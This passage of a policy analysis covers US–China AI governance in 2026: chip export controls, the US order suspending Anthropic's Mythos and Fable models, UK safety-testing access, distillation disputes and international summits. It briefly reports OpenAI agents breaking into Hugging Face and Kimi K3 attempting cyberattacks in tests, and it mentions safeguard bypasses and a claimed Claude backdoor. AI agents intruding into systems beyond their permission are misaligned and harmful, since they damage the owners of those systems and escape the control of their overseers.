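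Washington has also bargained with chip controls. In September 2025 it extended them to companies at least half owned by a firm on its trade blacklist, which China's commerce ministry called "extremely malicious" (Liu, *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*, 2025). Six weeks later, under a trade truce, Washington suspended the extension for a year and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earth metals. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to avoid a "blow up" with China (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). A government that expected these chips to cause a catastrophe would probably not relax controls on them in exchange for rare earths. As Wang argued, the controls are mostly about competition with China,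 and Washington would presumably want them even if every Chinese model were safe.

This affects how Beijing interprets American safety proposals. For example, Washington could propose that developers in both countries report every training run above 10^26 operations, with the type and location of the chips. An American developer would reveal little that its government couldn't easily find out. But The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. A Chinese developer that reported such chips would give Washington evidence for sanctions. A joint cap on training compute would be no more attractive to Beijing, because it would preserve the American lead. These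 measures would disadvantage China even if the American officials proposing them were entirely sincere about safety.

Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But the chip rule was due to take effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for calling for technical discussions without publishing its own agenda, which leaves American officials to propose many of the topics that Chinese officials then distrust.

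### Access to Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter barring foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

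The letter gave no technical details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government, so the concern didn't come only from officials.

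Britain lost access to Fable, a model whose safeguards UK AISI had tested before launch. The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that an unnamed source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures must not discriminate against partners and called the danger a "shared challenge", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

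People who defend computer systems also lost a tool. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* says that about 50 approved organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair vulnerabilities, and that more than 80 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. On 26 June officials let about 100 American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos again. If one of them found a flaw in software that a French hospital also runs, the hospital would benefit once the software's maker published a repair. But nobody could use Mythos to search for flaws in systems that only France has.

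The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The quoted terms don't mention allied governments.

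The June order addressed a real safety concern, but restricting access by nationality was a poor way to do it. A technique for bypassing safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and it would not make a model more dangerous in the hands of British testers. Officials probably used export law, which sorts people by nationality, because it was available and fast. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. Such a process could have restricted Fable for everyone except the testers until Anthropic repaired it.

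### Britain's lost and restored testing rights

A second interruption began in September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic launched the model on the 1st without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to this request, but the link is uncertain because the request became public weeks after the launch and Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

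Washington reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On the 12th he said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

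This dispute was more about the order of testing than the need for it. Washington may have reasonably wanted to see a dangerous American model first. But a simultaneous British test wouldn't have stopped American officials from doing their own, and two teams are more likely to find a fault than one.

European researchers drew different lessons from the June order. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models because Washington can switch American ones off. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's approach would be quicker, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that France's Mistral has fallen far behind. But contracts alone might not help much against a national security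 order, so Europe would have to rely mainly on the trade threats.

### The copying dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to respond similarly. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

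In a memo of 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to copy American models on an "industrial scale" (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Anthropic had said in February that it had linked 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Bessent warned that sanctions would be "on the table".

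Moonshot said that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry called the American charges baseless and an example of "AI hegemonism", and countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (The News International, *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*). In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation, the ministry described it as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is neutral, but that doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

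The timing makes it hard to accept the strongest form of the July charge, that Fable was the main source of Kimi K3's abilities. Anthropic's customers could use Fable for only a few days before 12 June and then from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected useful answers in that time and used them in the last stage of training. Earlier Claude models are a more plausible source, given what Anthropic reported in February.

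Kratsios and Anthropic also argued on safety grounds that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is a fair concern, and American and British testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But a model made without distillation can lack safeguards too, and a careful developer can add them to a distilled one. A safety rule would set a standard for the finished model, however the developer made it. Punishing distillation mainly protects American companies' investment, which is a legitimate aim but separate from safety. Congress seems to find that aim easy to support. The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish those responsible, in a year when the parties couldn't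 agree on a federal safety law.

China makes security claims about American models as well. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then banned Claude internally. The flaw may be real, and the American warnings about Chinese models may be accurate. But each government now has a commercial reason to find the other's models unsafe, so other countries have reason to discount both sets of warnings unless a third party can repeat the tests.

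### Who signed at the summits

Four summits on AI between 2023 and 2026 each produced a declaration. None of the declarations is legally binding.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and India | China, which took part |
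| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU | United States and UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and the UK | No major AI power |

The Bletchley Declaration came closest to addressing safety in the narrow sense. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. China signed the declaration but was not in the smaller group of governments and companies that agreed, on the second day of the summit, to test models before release.

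The Seoul statement was more specific. Its signatories agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China did not sign, and its reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the thresholds, or to joining a process that the United States and its allies had largely designed.

Refusal to sign the Paris summit statement is a poor guide to which governments cared about safety. The American refusal was partly about safety itself. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Yet the statement contained little on severe harm and dealt mostly with access, sustainability and inclusion, which the new administration disliked for other reasons. The British government, which also refused, had almost the opposite objection, that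 the text did not address national security enough and lacked practical clarity on global governance.

The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, a broad text about spreading AI's benefits in which safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. Kratsios told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatories rose over the four summits as the texts moved away from severe harm. Later hosts also invited more countries, so the broader subject doesn't fully explain the rise. But governments agreed on few new safety procedures between Bletchley and New Delhi, and smaller groups took the most practical steps on testing.

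### The United Nations, Shanghai and Pax Silica

In 2024 the United States and China still supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI.

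In February 2026, 117 countries in the General Assembly voted to approve the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate objected that the UN was overreaching. A country could make that objection without doubting the dangers of AI. China supports the UN's role, partly because it has many friends in the General Assembly and would rather have rules written there than by a group of American allies. The two governments disagree about who should have authority, and a panel that only summarises evidence would do little to change that.

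China also proposed an institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. The United States founded Pax Silica, a group it leads, in December 2025. According to Xiao, some in Washington saw the Chinese organisation as a response to Pax Silica. The original proposal came too early for that, but the rivalry may well have affected how China launched the organisation.

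Pax Silica's members promise to cooperate on supply chains for the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs, and to depend less on suppliers they don't trust. It doesn't test models or collect incident reports. The Chinese organisation has a wider purpose, including access to technology and common standards. At the Shanghai conference where China launched it, Xi made safety one of four themes in his speech, and the chair's statement called for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists and criminal networks. The United States could agree with nearly all of that and still decline to join, since joining would help China set the world's standards.

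The UK hopes to mediate between these groups. At the UN in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI, and said the issue would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Britain has a respected testing institute, but Beijing may doubt Britain's neutrality because the country took part in the founding meeting of Pax Silica and needs Washington's goodwill to test American models.

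### Countries outside the two blocs

Most countries didn't write any of these rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them, while seven countries had joined all seven. Kenya is the only African member of the network of government testing institutes. The UN gives every country a vote, which is an advantage for the excluded governments regardless of the UN's technical skill.

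They also want access to the technology. The November chip rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington thinks chips in these countries are more likely to end up in China. Buyers with an American parent company don't need a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for Washington's decision. The Commerce Department could also impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

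Singapore shows that good relations provide little protection. It helped run the institute network's first joint test and took part in founding Pax Silica, but it is still on the list. Washington can point to evidence of diversion, since data centres in the region have served Chinese customers on a large scale. Even so, a Singaporean official who has spent three years cooperating on AI safety might reasonably ask what the country received in return.

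Many governments avoid choosing a bloc. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, during the summit where China and the United States both signed India's declaration. India and the United Arab Emirates, another Pax Silica member, also belong to BRICS with China. These memberships are compatible as long as the groups deal with different things. They would become harder to combine if Washington made access to chips conditional on refusing Chinese models, or if Beijing made a similar demand.

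An AI agreement could be modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Countries could receive computing power, models and help with cyber defence if they met safety conditions, such as securing model weights and reporting incidents. Nearly every country joined the nuclear treaty, but India never did, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep weapons it denied to everyone else. An AI agreement that let American and Chinese companies build frontier models but offered others only access would invite the same complaint.

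These countries could suffer as much from an engineered pandemic as any other, and perhaps more if their hospitals are weak. They object to how benefits and authority are distributed, and have shown little sign of opposing safety duties themselves. But a government that never had a chance to amend a rule has less reason to enforce it, so leaving these countries out of writing the rules could eventually make the rules less effective.

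### Whether safety work can be kept separate

After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reports. Governments have had several opportunities since 2024 to try separating the two subjects. If they can, they could cooperate on safety whatever happens over chips.

| Dispute | Safety work at the time | What happened |
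|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, May 2024 | First US–China talks on AI, in Geneva | China turned the discussion to the controls, and there was no second round |
| American arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | US–China talks on nuclear arms control | China suspended them, but agreed that November on human control of nuclear weapons |
| The June 2026 access order | Joint work by the American and British institutes | They published a test of Kimi K3 three weeks after the order ended |
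| Charges of copying, July to September 2026 | Preparations for a US–China dialogue | Both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel in late September |
| White House request to withhold models, September 2026 | British testing of American models | It was interrupted for at least some models and resumed in October |
| The chip rule of November 2026 | Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen | The meeting went ahead, and both governments reported remarks on keeping AI under human control |

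The United States and China kept talking through some serious disputes, while the United States and Britain, close allies, had their testing interrupted. American and Chinese officials could announce a dialogue without handing over a chip or a model, but British testers needed the models, which Washington wanted to control. The American and British institutes had an easier time testing Kimi K3 because a Chinese company had made it available.

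The record of US–China cooperation is still thin. The two governments have mostly shown that they can agree to talk during a dispute. There is no public evidence that either has used the incident channel, so outsiders don't know whether it would work in the week after new sanctions. Outcomes have also varied with how much the leaders wanted a deal. In 2024 a disagreement about chips ended the Geneva talks, but in November 2026 a stricter chip rule didn't stop a summit that both presidents wanted.

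According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Using the model required no agreement between governments and no permission from Beijing, because anyone can download it. Neither Beijing nor Washington could have withdrawn it during a trade dispute.

Governments could protect allied testing more directly. The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, the day after Britain announced its restored access. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says it covers information on frontier risks, good practice in evaluation, and possibly staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Washington can't suspend that partnership, but it can limit which American models the partners receive. An exemption in US export law for named government testers would deal with that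 problem. The testers would have to protect the models to American standards, and the exemption would apply automatically, so British ministers wouldn't have to ask the White House for access.
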